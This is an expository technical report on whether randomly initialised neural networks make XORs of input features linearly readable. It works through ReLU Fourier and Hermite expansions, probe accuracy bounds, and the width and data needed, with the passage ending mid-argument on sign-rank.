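# Do randomly initialised networks compute XOR and other combinations of their input features?

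## The question and the concepts it needs

The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes/no properties is true when exactly one of them holds. Comparing a weighted sum of the two properties with a threshold cannot compute it, so a neural network needs a nonlinear step to do so. In the winter of 2023–24, researchers disputed whether networks compute XORs only when training rewards it or whether random weights also produce them. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) had shown that methods meant to extract a large language model's knowledge without labelled examples tend to find whatever property stands out most in the model's internal state. In the online discussion of that paper, co-author Rohin Shah suggested that a language model which represents two properties may represent their XOR by default. Sam Marks doubted this and ran a test to refute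 it, but in January 2024 he reported that the model did represent the XORs. Fabien Roger then asked whether networks with random weights do too, and found that they do only if the input repeats each property many times.

The question about XOR arose from contrast-consistent search, a method that completes a question with a "true" answer and a "false" one, then looks for a readout that gives opposite outputs for the two versions. Farquhar and colleagues added the same irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", to the end of both versions, and the method sometimes learned to tell banana from shed. Marks could not see how, since a banana detector would give the same output for both versions. Shah replied that the method had found the XOR of "ends in banana" and "has the answer false", which does differ between the versions. That explanation works only if a linear rule can read the XOR from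 the model's internal state. Shah offered it as a guess about a recurring pattern and did not extend it to arbitrary pairs of properties. Marks named the general claim RAX, for "representation of arbitrary XORs".

### Features, layers and probes

In this report, a feature is a yes/no property of the input, such as whether a text contains the word "not". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function of the input text alone, so it exists whether or not any network represents it. On this view, the XOR of two features is also a feature, and we can ask whether a given network makes it available. We code features as 0/1 or −1/+1, whichever is convenient. In the −1/+1 coding, the product of two features is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so the XOR is true exactly when the product is −1.

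Each layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) turns one list of numbers into another, starting with the input. Each neuron in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The number of neurons is the layer's width, and their outputs are its activations. Together, the activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

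Without the nonlinear function, a network of any depth would reduce to a single weighted sum, which cannot compute XOR. Adding one well-chosen nonlinear neuron is enough to compute it. For features a and b coded 0/1, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise, so a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) is their XOR.

Training starts from weights drawn at random, often from a bell curve centred on zero, and adjusts them bit by bit to reduce the network's errors. A random layer is one that keeps its starting weights.

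Roger's random networks also had skip connections, as language models do. With a skip connection, each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. According to *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (2025), Kaiming He and colleagues proposed these connections in 2016 because networks trained worse as they got deeper, and a block with a skip connection can more easily learn to pass its input on unchanged. The running total is called the residual stream. It matters for XOR because it carries the original a and b to later layers, where a readout can combine them with whatever the blocks have added.

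Researchers use a linear probe to find out what a set of activations contains. They freeze the network, run labelled inputs through it and record the activations. Then they fit one weight per neuron and a threshold, so that the weighted sum predicts the label, and test the probe on held-out inputs. They keep the probe linear because one with its own hidden layer could compute the XOR from a and b itself, so its success would not show that the network had computed it.

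### Four corners and one line

If a and b, coded 0/1, are plotted on two axes, every input lands on a corner of a square. The line a + b = 1.5 cuts off the corner (1,1), which gives AND, and the line a + b = 0.5 cuts off (0,0), which gives OR. XOR is true at (1,0) and (0,1) and false at (0,0) and (1,1), so a line would have to separate these two pairs. Each pair lies on a diagonal of the square, and the diagonals cross at the centre. If both true corners are on one side of a line, so is the centre, which is halfway between them. By the same reasoning, the false corners would put the centre on the other side, so no line can separate the pairs. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof of this limitation in 1969. According to the university course chapter *The XOR Problem*, funding agencies took it as a sign that neural networks were a dead end and moved their money elsewhere.

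A line can still get three corners right. The OR line misclassifies only (1,1). If the four combinations are equally common, its accuracy is 75%, and no line does better. On unbalanced data, the best line misclassifies the rarest corner, so the maximum accuracy is one minus that corner's share of the data, or 90% if the rarest combination makes up a tenth of the inputs. Adding other features to the probe does not help if they are independent of a and b, because for any fixed values of those features the probe is still a line across the same square. So on balanced data, only accuracy above 75% is evidence of XOR.

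Regression is usually scored by R², the share of the target's variance that the best linear readout explains. If the features s and t are each −1 or +1, with all four combinations equally common, the product st encodes their XOR. This product averages zero, and so do st × s, which equals t, and st × t, which equals s. The XOR is thus uncorrelated with both features, and its R² is exactly 0, even though a linear classifier gets 75% accuracy on the same data.

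One extra direction in the activations changes all this, and not only for XOR. A Boolean function of two features assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four corners, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. Write f₁₀ for the value at a = 1, b = 0, and so on. Then any of the 16 is

f(a,b) = f₀₀ + (f₁₀ − f₀₀)·a + (f₀₁ − f₀₀)·b + (f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀)·ab,

as one can check by putting in the corners one at a time. The constant 1 and the quantities a, b and ab therefore suffice for every Boolean function of the two features. XOR comes out as a + b − 2ab, and turning this round gives ab = (a + b − XOR)/2. A network with linear readouts for a, b and their XOR thus has a linear readout for all 16. This was Shah's reason for thinking that a language model might represent XORs by default: for the price of one more dimension, later layers can read off any combination of the two features. The price does mount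 up, since 100 features make 4,950 pairs.

The XOR of two features a and b is not always more artificial than a or b. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white did poorly, at 62–75%, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. A stone is mine when its colour matches that of the player to move, so "mine or yours" is the XOR of the stone's colour and the player's, up to a negation. In this network, the XOR was easier to read than the stone's colour. Logically, any of the three features can be treated as the XOR of the other two, because the XOR of b with "a XOR b" is a.

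### What "computes XOR" can mean

Saying that a network computes the XOR of a and b could mean that its output is the XOR, as with a network trained on that task. It could also mean that a linear probe can read the XOR from the network's internal activations, whatever the output is, or that later layers use the XOR, so that changing it in the activations changes the output to match. The dispute about random networks concerns linear readability, because nobody expects an untrained network to output the XOR of two features picked by an experimenter, and its later layers have not learned to use anything.

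Lee and colleagues find that the literature often conflates readability with use. They want researchers to specify, for every claim of this type, which of the two it is about, as well as the model, the place in the model, the feature, the inputs and the error tolerated. "Random networks represent XOR" leaves almost all of these unspecified. It could be true only of wide layers, or only for inputs in which few features hold at once. Showing use requires intervening on the activations, which a probe does not do. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that the XORs Marks found may be readable but unused.

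A quantity can also be readable without training, so readability is limited evidence of what a network has learned. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a random feature map with enough dimensions allows a linear readout of almost any smooth function of its input. In their simulation, they passed two continuous quantities through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained ReLU network. By a width of about 100 neurons, a linear readout recovered both quantities with R² close to 1, as well as it did from a trained network. The simulation did not test whether a readout could recover a product of two quantities among many others. The width needed for XOR still has to be worked out.

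### Separable, or readable to within ε

Hänni and colleagues define a weak and a strong sense in which a linear probe can read a feature. A feature is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the activations is lower on every input where the feature is false than on any input where it is true, though the difference may be arbitrarily small. A feature is ε-linearly represented if some weighted sum plus a constant gives the feature's value, 0 or 1, with an error below ε on every allowed input. For ε up to one half, the strong condition implies the weak one, because the readout is below ε when the feature is false and above 1 − ε when it is true.

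The square shows that the converse fails. For any weighted sum of a and b plus a constant, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as the values at (1,0) and (0,1). For AND, those totals should be 1 and 0. The errors at the four corners must account for this difference of 1, so at least one error is ¼ or more. The readout (a + b)/2 − ¼ has an error of exactly ¼ at every corner. For XOR, the totals should be 0 and 2, so at least one error is ½ or more, and no such readout does better than a constant output of ½.

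| Function | Written with 1, a, b and ab | Can one line cut it off? | Smallest worst-case error of a linear readout from a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | yes | 0 |
| a AND b | ab | yes | ¼ |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | yes | ¼ |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | no | ½ |

Margins can be much thinner than on the square. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and the features are "x is positive" and "y is positive". Both are separable, but a readout needs enormous weights to give a value near 1 at x = 0.001 and near 0 at x = −0.001, and there are always closer pairs. A ReLU layer can stretch a small difference only by a finite factor, so no next layer, however wide, lets a readout compute the AND of these features with an error below ½ on every input.

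Hänni and colleagues use this same example for a stronger theorem, that no MLP layer makes the AND even separable. This claim is too strong, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y) equals the smaller of x and y, which is positive exactly when both features are true. The AND is therefore separable after a layer with these three ReLUs, but the margin shrinks to zero near the boundary, where a little noise would erase it. Features that are merely separable can fail to combine in the next layer into anything with a dependable margin.

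A network can compute the XOR of two features that are ε-linearly represented. Let â and b̂ be readouts of a and b with errors below ε, so that their sum is off by less than 2ε. With the neuron from before, â + b̂ − 2·ReLU(â + b̂ − 1) gives the XOR with an error below 2ε, because the formula never magnifies an error in the sum. This requires â and b̂ to be readable after the layer, which a skip connection makes possible. It also requires a neuron whose weights have been set for this pair of features, by hand or by training. A random layer has no such neuron, so any XOR it contains must come from neurons that mix a and b with every other input.

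## How a random neuron comes to carry an XOR term

A ReLU neuron with random weights produces products of its inputs because its output has a kink at zero. To see where the products come from, split the function into two parts:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

A ReLU neuron's output can be written as ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. When z is positive the two parts add up to z, and when z is negative they cancel. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) uses the same identity in the form |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The z/2 part is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it cannot help with XOR, and all the products of inputs are in |z|/2.

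### Two features

Take features a and b in −1/+1 coding and a neuron with weights 3 and 1 and no bias, so that z = 3a + b. When a and b agree, |z| is 4. When they differ, |z| is 2. So |z| = 3 + ab, and

ReLU(3a + b) = (3a + b)/2 + (3 + ab)/2.

| a | b | 3a + b | (3a + b)/2 | (3 + ab)/2 | ReLU(3a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
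| −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Rearranging gives ab = 2·ReLU(3a + b) − 3a − b − 3. A linear readout of this one neuron and the raw inputs therefore gives the XOR exactly, although nobody chose the weights to compute it. Almost any other weights would also work. With weights u and v, the coefficient of ab in the neuron's output is half the smaller of |u| and |v|, with the sign of uv. This coefficient is zero only if one of the weights is exactly zero, which has probability zero when the weights are drawn from a bell curve.

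If the readout has no access to the raw inputs, other neurons have to cancel the linear part. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) does this with four hand-set neurons: ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). A random neuron without a bias is active on exactly two neighbouring corners of the square, either the two where a = +1, a = −1, b = +1 or b = −1. These four cases are equally likely if the weights are independent and Gaussian. Three such neurons and a threshold are enough to compute XOR exactly unless all three are active on the same two corners, which happens with probability 1/16. The activations are then all zero on the other two corners, so no readout can distinguish those corners.

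### Expanding a neuron into products

A neuron with many inputs mixes them all, so finding the XOR of one pair in its output requires a way to separate the output into terms. Any function of n features coded as −1 or +1 can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a constant, a multiple of each feature, a multiple of each product of two features, and so on up to a multiple of the product of all n. This is the Fourier expansion on the Boolean cube. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likens the products to the sines and cosines in ordinary Fourier analysis. The number of features in a product is its degree.

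The coefficient of a product is the average, over all 2ⁿ inputs, of the function times that product. The neuron above has outputs 4, 2, 0 and 0, and on the same inputs ab is +1, −1, −1 and +1. The coefficient of ab is therefore (4 − 2 − 0 + 0)/4 = ½, which matches the formula.

When features are coded as −1 (false) or +1 (true), the product of several features gives their parity, which depends only on whether an even or odd number of them are false. XOR is the two-feature case, so it needs only the product term. AND and OR each need four terms: a constant, both features and their product, all with coefficients of size ½. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) works this out for AND, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) does so for OR.

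If the features are independent and each is true half the time, different products are uncorrelated, so the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant, add up to the function's variance. For the 3-and-1 neuron, these squares are 2.25 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.25 for ab, so the pair term accounts for 9% of the variance.

### Many features

Now let z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with Gaussian weights, no bias, and independent features that are equally likely to be −1 or +1. We can find the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ by holding the other n − 2 features fixed and running xᵢ and xⱼ through their four combinations. If z stays on one side of zero for all four, the neuron is linear over those inputs and they contribute nothing to the coefficient. The coefficient therefore comes only from inputs where the rest of the sum is close enough to zero for xᵢ and xⱼ to switch the neuron on or off.

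If a neuron has ten input features, each with a weight of 1, two of them can switch it only when the other eight split four against four. This happens on 70 of the eight features' 256 settings, or 27%. Each of those settings contributes ½, so the pair's XOR coefficient is ½ × 70/256 ≈ 0.137.

For random weights, an approximation is easier. With many features, z follows roughly a bell curve with standard deviation σ = ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The Hermite expansion writes a function of such a variable as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use it to estimate a random network's average output without running any inputs through it. With ReLU in their formula for the coefficients, the expansion begins

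ReLU(z) ≈ 0.40σ + z/2 + (0.20/σ)(z² − σ²) + …,

where 0.40 is 1/√(2π), the height of the standard bell curve at its centre. The square of z contains the terms wᵢ²xᵢ², which add up to σ² because xᵢ² is always 1. It also contains 2wᵢwⱼxᵢxⱼ for every pair. So z² − σ² is made up entirely of pair terms, and the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ in the neuron's output is about

0.40·wᵢwⱼ/‖w‖.

This approximation gives 0.126 for the ten equal weights and 0.0399 for a hundred equal weights, compared with true values of 0.137 and 0.0402. It is less accurate with only two features, giving 0.38 for the 3-and-1 neuron, where the true value is 0.5. If each weight has variance 1/n, as is common at initialisation, ‖w‖ is close to 1 and the coefficient is typically about 0.4/n.

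The same expansion gives the share of the variance that comes from each kind of term. The variance of the neuron's output is σ²(½ − 1/(2π)), or 0.341σ². The linear part contributes σ²/4 (73%), and the pair terms together contribute σ²/(4π) (23%). Products of four features contribute about 2%, and longer products contribute the rest.

XOR terms thus account for almost a quarter of the variance in a random ReLU neuron's output, a large share for an untrained network. But that share is divided among n(n−1)/2 pairs of features. With 100 features, each of the 4,950 pairs accounts for about 0.005% of the variance, while each single feature accounts for 0.7%, about 150 times as much.

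This thinning out would happen with any activation function. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. Random weights are drawn the same way for every feature, so every pair has the same squared coefficient on average, and these squared coefficients cannot add up to more than the neuron's mean squared output. The number of pairs grows like n², so the average squared coefficient must shrink at least as fast as 1/n². Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) had already proved, in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, that for ReLU it shrinks no faster than that.

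The symmetry also bears on whether the XORs are arbitrary, as Marks claims. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) proves that in the wide random networks it analyses, the strength of a product of features depends only on how many features are in it. In a single neuron, products are stronger for pairs with large weights, but across the whole layer, they are no stronger for meaningful pairs than for meaningless ones.

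### What the activation function decides

Pair terms require a nonlinear function, but not all nonlinear functions produce them. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Therefore, in a tanh network without biases, XOR of −1/+1 inputs is not linearly separable at any width.

The proof uses an input x and its opposite −x, in which every feature is reversed. Reversing both a and b leaves ab unchanged, so x and −x have the same XOR label. But every activation changes sign, so the readout's weighted sum goes from v to −v. Suppose a threshold θ separates the classes, with the true cases above it. For a true case, v and −v are both above θ, so θ must be negative. For a false case, both are below θ, so θ must also be positive, which is a contradiction.

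Adding layers does not help, because a composition of odd functions is odd. Skip connections do not help either, because they only add the input back in. On balanced data, the R² for XOR is exactly 0. Accuracy cannot exceed 75%, because a probe with a positive threshold can classify at most one input of each opposite pair as true, and a probe with a negative threshold can classify at most one as false. A probe on the raw features has the same ceiling, so a bias-free tanh network is no better than its input for finding XOR, however many neurons it has.

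Odd functions produce products of odd degree. For the sign function, which outputs only −1 or +1, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues find nonzero Hermite terms at every odd degree and at no even degree. A random layer of such neurons therefore has terms for the parity of three features but none for the XOR of two.

ReLU without a bias has nearly the reverse pattern. It is the sum of a linear function and an even one, |z|/2, and an even function has no products of odd degree. Its first layer therefore contains single features and products of two or four features, but no products of three. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2020), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues call this case degenerate and move the kink to 0.5 in their simulations to avoid it. Training the weights does not add the missing terms. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different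 Frequencies* (2019), a bias-free network with 2,000 hidden neurons was trained on 51 points from the curve cos(3θ), whose frequency is odd. It fit every point using even frequencies, and its output between the points was wrong.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues saw some evidence of the same gap in an experiment with −1/+1 features. They trained only the readout of a random ReLU layer on the target x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅. Because x₀ was +1 in all the training data, a shorter version of each term, without x₀, fit the data equally well. The model learned x₁x₂ instead of x₀x₁x₂, but it gave equal coefficients to x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅, because three-way terms in this layer are about as weak as four-way ones. The three-way terms are present only because the neurons had small random biases. With a polynomial activation, (1 + z)⁶, the model learned the shorter version of both terms.

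The next layer closes the gap because its neurons receive both pair terms and single features and multiply them together. The same pattern holds for GELU and SiLU, two smooth functions similar to ReLU that many language models use, because each is also z/2 plus an even function. For GELU with σ = 1, the constant in the pair coefficient is 0.42, compared with 0.40 for ReLU.

### Bias and input coding

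A bias breaks the symmetry that keeps XOR out of a tanh layer. A tanh neuron with weights 1 and 1 and no bias outputs 0.96, 0, 0 and −0.96 on the four inputs, so its pair coefficient is 0. Adding a bias of 1 changes the outputs to 0.995, 0.76, 0.76 and −0.76, and the pair coefficient to −0.32.

In a ReLU neuron the pair terms are there already, and a bias changes their size. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) gives the Hermite coefficients for a bias b. When ‖w‖ = 1, the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is about 0.40·e^(−b²/2)·wᵢwⱼ. Three-way terms appear too, in proportion to b. The variance shares follow from these coefficients:

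| Bias, in standard deviations of the weighted sum | Inputs on which the neuron is active | Constant in the pair coefficient | Linear share | Pair share | Three-way share | Higher products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 0.24 | 37% | 43% | 14% | 6% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 73% | 23% | 0% | 3% |
| +1 | 84% | 0.24 | 94% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

A positive or negative bias weakens the pair terms because fewer inputs land near the kink. But a negative bias raises their share of the variance, because it shrinks the linear part even more. A neuron with a large positive bias is almost always on, so it is close to linear.

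Coding the features as 0/1 has the same effect as adding a bias. A 0/1 feature is (1 + x)/2, where x is the same feature in −1/+1 coding, so the neuron's weighted sum becomes ½(w₁ + … + wₙ) + ½(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). The first term is the same for every input, so it acts as a bias. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) likewise treats a bias as the weight on an extra constant input.

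If the weights are Gaussian with mean zero, this hidden bias varies from neuron to neuron, with about the same standard deviation as the part of the sum that depends on the input. A bias of −1 or +1 in the table is therefore typical for balanced 0/1 features. Pooled over all the neurons in such a layer, the linear part has 85% of the variance and the pair terms have 12%, half their share in −1/+1 coding. For ReLU, then, the coding affects how strong the XOR terms are. For tanh without explicit biases, it decides whether there are any. (Sparse 0/1 inputs, with few features true at once, behave differently and have a later section to themselves.)

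### What a skip connection adds

The largest part of a zero-bias ReLU neuron's output is z/2, which interferes with reading out XOR. With a skip connection, the readout can subtract z/2 exactly, as it subtracted 3a + b in the two-feature example. This leaves |z|/2, and pair terms make up 88% of its variance.

Without a skip connection, the readout has to weight the neurons so that their linear parts cancel. This adds one condition for each of the n features, so it can require up to n additional neurons, a small share of a wide layer.

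The skip connection creates no products of its own, and it can make the random layer's products less prominent. *Neural Redshift* (2024) measured how complex the functions of untrained networks are, partly by their Fourier content. Complexity generally rose with the size of the weights, by an amount that depended strongly on the activation function, but it rose less in networks with skip connections. In a ReLU block without biases, larger weights scale the linear part and the products equally, so the products grow only relative to the raw input that the skip connection carries past the block. A linear probe's weights can compensate for small products, unless the products are so small that noise hides them.

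With two features, subtracting the linear part is enough to isolate the XOR term, because |3a + b| contains only one product. With 100 features, |z| contains the sum of all 4,950 pair terms and some longer products, and any one pair accounts for about 0.02% of the variance of |z|. A single neuron's output is not enough to separate these terms. Other neurons have different weights, so they add up the same products with different signs and sizes, and a readout that combines enough neurons can cancel all the pair terms but one.

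## How wide a random layer must be

A probe has only one adjustable weight per neuron with which to cancel the products of all the other pairs. This limit alone sets a minimum width, which we can calculate without knowing the layer's weights.

### Counting directions

Suppose n features are independent, each true half the time and coded as −1 or +1. Their n(n−1)/2 pairwise products are then uncorrelated, and each has variance 1.

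In a layer of m neurons, every linear readout is a weighted sum of the m activations plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the readouts form a space of at most m dimensions. We can choose uncorrelated readouts g₁, …, gₘ that span this space and each have variance 1. The R² of a pair product is then the sum of its squared correlations with these readouts.

To add up the R² of all the pairs, start with g₁. Its squared correlation with a pair product is the share of g₁'s variance that this product accounts for, and such shares cannot add up to more than 1. The same goes for each of the other readouts. The R² values of all the pairs therefore add up to at most m, and

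average R² over all pairs ≤ m / (n(n−1)/2).

This argument doesn't depend on random weights, the activation function or the layer's depth, so the bound also holds for trained layers. Training can only change how the total is divided among the XORs. If the probe can also read the raw features, one neuron with well-chosen weights is enough to make one XOR perfectly readable, so 400 such neurons can do this for 400 XORs and leave the rest at zero. In a random layer, no pair has an advantage, so each gets a small part of the total.

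A skip connection does not raise the limit, because the n extra numbers it gives the probe carry single features, which are uncorrelated with every pair product. Without a skip connection the limit is a little tighter, because a layer from which all n features are perfectly readable has at most m − n left for the pairs.

The bound assumes that all 2ⁿ combinations of features are equally common. In practice, n is the number of features that vary in the data, not the number the model can represent. A test set in which only ten independent features vary has 45 pairs of features, and a layer of a few hundred neurons is wide enough for all of them. The layer can also be much narrower if only a few features are true at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Garg and colleagues, proves that for inputs with at most k true features out of N, on the order of k² log N neurons are enough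 to store all N features so that they can be read out linearly.

### From R² to accuracy

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy, so the ceiling on R² needs translating. Let y be the XOR in −1/+1 coding and ŷ the best linear readout. For a least-squares fit, the average of ŷ × y and the variance of ŷ both equal R². So ŷ averages R² on inputs where y is +1 and −R² where y is −1, and its variance within each class is R² − R⁴, or R²(1 − R²). The probe guesses the sign of ŷ and errs when the scatter within a class carries ŷ across zero. If the scatter is roughly bell-shaped, which is plausible when it consists of leftovers from many other products, the accuracy is

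Φ(√(R²/(1−R²))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The formula gives 50% when R² is zero, although the best line on the raw features gets 75%, because of how the probe is fitted. On balanced data, least squares and logistic regression (the usual way to fit a probe) both minimise their loss by giving a and b zero weight. Training a probe on plenty of balanced data therefore does not produce the 75% line unless someone searches for it deliberately. An accuracy such as 62% can come from a weak XOR signal, but it does not prove that there is one.

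With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs. A layer of 400 neurons has a ceiling of 400/4,950, or 8%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%. With 4,000 neurons the ceiling is 81% and the accuracy about 98%. (The 400 hand-set neurons would do worse on average, at 54%, with 400 XORs always right and 4,550 at chance.)

A random ReLU layer stays somewhat below the ceiling because its neurons also contain products of four or more features. In a neuron without a bias, these have about 0.14 times the variance of the pair terms. If we treat them as noise that is independent from neuron to neuron, treat the weights on the pair products as independent too, and let the probe subtract the linear parts through a skip connection, random-matrix theory gives an equation for the average R²:

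R²/(1 − R²) = (m / number of pairs) / (0.14 + 1 − R²).

The left side is the squared signal-to-noise ratio from the accuracy formula. It grows with the number of neurons per pair. Two kinds of noise hold it down: the longer products (0.14) and whatever the readout has failed to cancel of the other pairs (1 − R²). For 100 features and unlimited data, the results are:

| Neurons | Ceiling on average R² | Accuracy at the ceiling | Estimated R², random ReLU layer | Estimated accuracy |
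|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8% | 62% | 7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 69% | 17% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 79% | 33% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 81% | 98% | 60% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 99.8% |

Narrow random layers come close to the upper limit. They fall furthest below it when the number of neurons is near the number of feature pairs, because cancelling interference from the other pairs then requires large readout weights, which also amplify the noise. With about twice as many neurons as pairs, a random layer makes nearly every pairwise XOR readable.

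### The degree theorem

Ghorbani and colleagues prove a version of this for large n. They draw inputs uniformly from a sphere in n dimensions, give each neuron a random direction as its weights, and train only the readout, with unlimited data. The target can be any function fixed before the weights are drawn.

The result depends on which powers of n the width falls between. If the number of neurons is larger than n^ℓ and smaller than n^(ℓ+1), each by a factor that grows with n, the best readout captures the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ or less, and essentially nothing else. The error therefore falls in steps as the layer widens, near n, n² and n³ neurons. A pair product has degree two and no linear part, so the best readout from a layer with far fewer than n² neurons approximates it no better than a constant guess. The counting bound gives the same n² scaling, since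 there are about n²/2 pairs. It also applies at a given finite width, where the steps are gradual.

Simulations with n = 20, 30, 50 and 100 inputs used a quadratic target: the sum of the squares of the first half of the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the second half. In rotated coordinates this is a sum of n/2 separate pair products, because x² − y² equals 2uv, where u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. The target therefore tests the same kind of combination as XOR, although it would always be zero for −1/+1 features. The inputs on the sphere and the random weights are distributed the same way in every direction, so reading out this target is as hard as reading out a sum of pair products of the original inputs. At the widths tested, the random layers did no better than a constant guess.

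Networks with chosen weights need far fewer neurons. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that on the order of n neurons can closely approximate this target, and a cubic one too. For the cubic target, with 30 and 50 inputs, they gave each neuron a weight on just one input and fitted only the readout, which brought the error well below that of a constant guess. This is consistent with the counting bound, which limits how many different targets one layer can fit. On the order of n neurons are enough for one sum of products, but the same neurons cannot also compute the product of every other pair of inputs.

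The gap appears even when the target is a single ReLU neuron. By the theorem, a random layer with between n and n² neurons can fit only the linear part of that neuron's output, which is 73% of the variance when the neuron has no bias. But gradient descent on a one-neuron network can learn the target completely. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that when the target neuron has large weights, either the number of random neurons or the size of the readout weights must grow exponentially with n to bring the squared error below 1/50.

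Pairwise XOR is one of the easy cases, because the required width grows exponentially with the degree and pairwise XOR has a degree of only two. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that wide networks trained from random weights can learn low-degree polynomials, but their guarantee is loose. For degree two, it requires a width that grows like the 48th power of n, compared with the second power in the degree theorem.

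The theorem for the sphere had to be extended to yes/no features before it applied to XOR itself. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, proved the same staircase for inputs drawn uniformly from all combinations of −1 and +1, with weights that are also −1 or +1 up to a common scale. On these inputs, the degree-two part of a function consists only of the pair products. A ReLU without a bias violates the theorem's conditions only at degree three and above, where it has no odd terms, so the step at n² is unaffected.

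### Too few examples

A probe can also miss an XOR that is present because it has too little training data. Suppose we fit it on s labelled inputs by least squares, with or without the usual penalty on large weights. The fitted weight vector is then a combination of the s activation vectors seen in training. For a given set of training inputs, the probes for all possible XORs therefore lie in one space of at most s dimensions, and the counting argument applies again with s in place of m:

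average R² over all pairs ≤ s / (n(n−1)/2).

For 100 features and 1,000 examples, the ceiling is 20%, or about 69% accuracy, even if the layer has a million neurons. Ghorbani and colleagues prove their limit on data by the same exchange of neurons for examples. With far fewer than n² examples, no readout of this type can learn a pair product, even from an infinitely wide random layer. Their proof assumes only that the layer's weights favour no direction in the input space, so stacking more random Gaussian layers does not help.

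Mei and colleagues analyse finite width and finite data together and find that the number of neurons or the number of examples, whichever is smaller, determines which degrees the probe can fit. Once a layer has many more neurons than there are examples, adding more makes no difference. When the two numbers are about equal, the probe can do much worse. In their simulation with 50 inputs, the test error of an unpenalised fit rose sharply at that point. A researcher who widens a layer while keeping the data fixed could therefore see accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that the XOR had become harder to read.

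Marks fitted the probes in his post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, on about 2,400 short statements in a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, so data was the scarcer resource. The probes were right almost every time. If 100 independent features had varied in those statements, the average R² over all pairs could have been at most 48%, or about 83% accuracy. Since the probes did better than that, either far fewer features varied or the pairs he tested were much easier to read than most. Both are plausible for statements built from templates.

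As an exception to the limit on data, a probe that penalises the absolute size of its weights can find an XOR from relatively few examples if one neuron carries it, because such a probe tends to use only a few neurons. This helps with networks that devote neurons to particular XORs, but not with a random layer, which spreads every XOR over all its neurons.

### XORs of many features

Taken literally, RAX also covers XORs of more than two features. If a model represents b XOR c, that is a feature too, so the model should also represent a XOR (b XOR c), and so on. Marks noted that N features then lead to about 2^N XORs, one for each subset. A commenter on his post asked whether any function could map N yes/no features into a number of dimensions polynomial in N so that a linear probe could find every XOR.

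The R² bound does not settle this, because the commenter asked only for linear separability, which can require fewer dimensions. With two features, the three XORs are a, b and a XOR b. Each splits the four combinations of a and b into two pairs. If three of the combinations are at the corners of a triangle and the fourth is inside it, a line can make any of these splits by separating the inner point and one corner from the other two corners. So two dimensions are enough to separate three uncorrelated features, although the average R² in two dimensions is at most 2/3.

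Another commenter answered the question with a theorem by Jürgen Forster. The argument uses a table with a row for each of the 2ⁿ inputs and a column for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of features. Each cell contains the product of the subset's features on that input, which is +1 or −1. If m activations make every column linearly separable, then each row has a vector containing the activations and a 1, and each column has a vector containing the probe's weights and its threshold. The inner product of the two vectors has the sign shown in the cell. The table's sign-rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which such vectors exist, so here it is at most m + 1.

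Forster proved that the sign-rank of any table of +1s and −1s is at least

√(rows × columns) / spectral norm,

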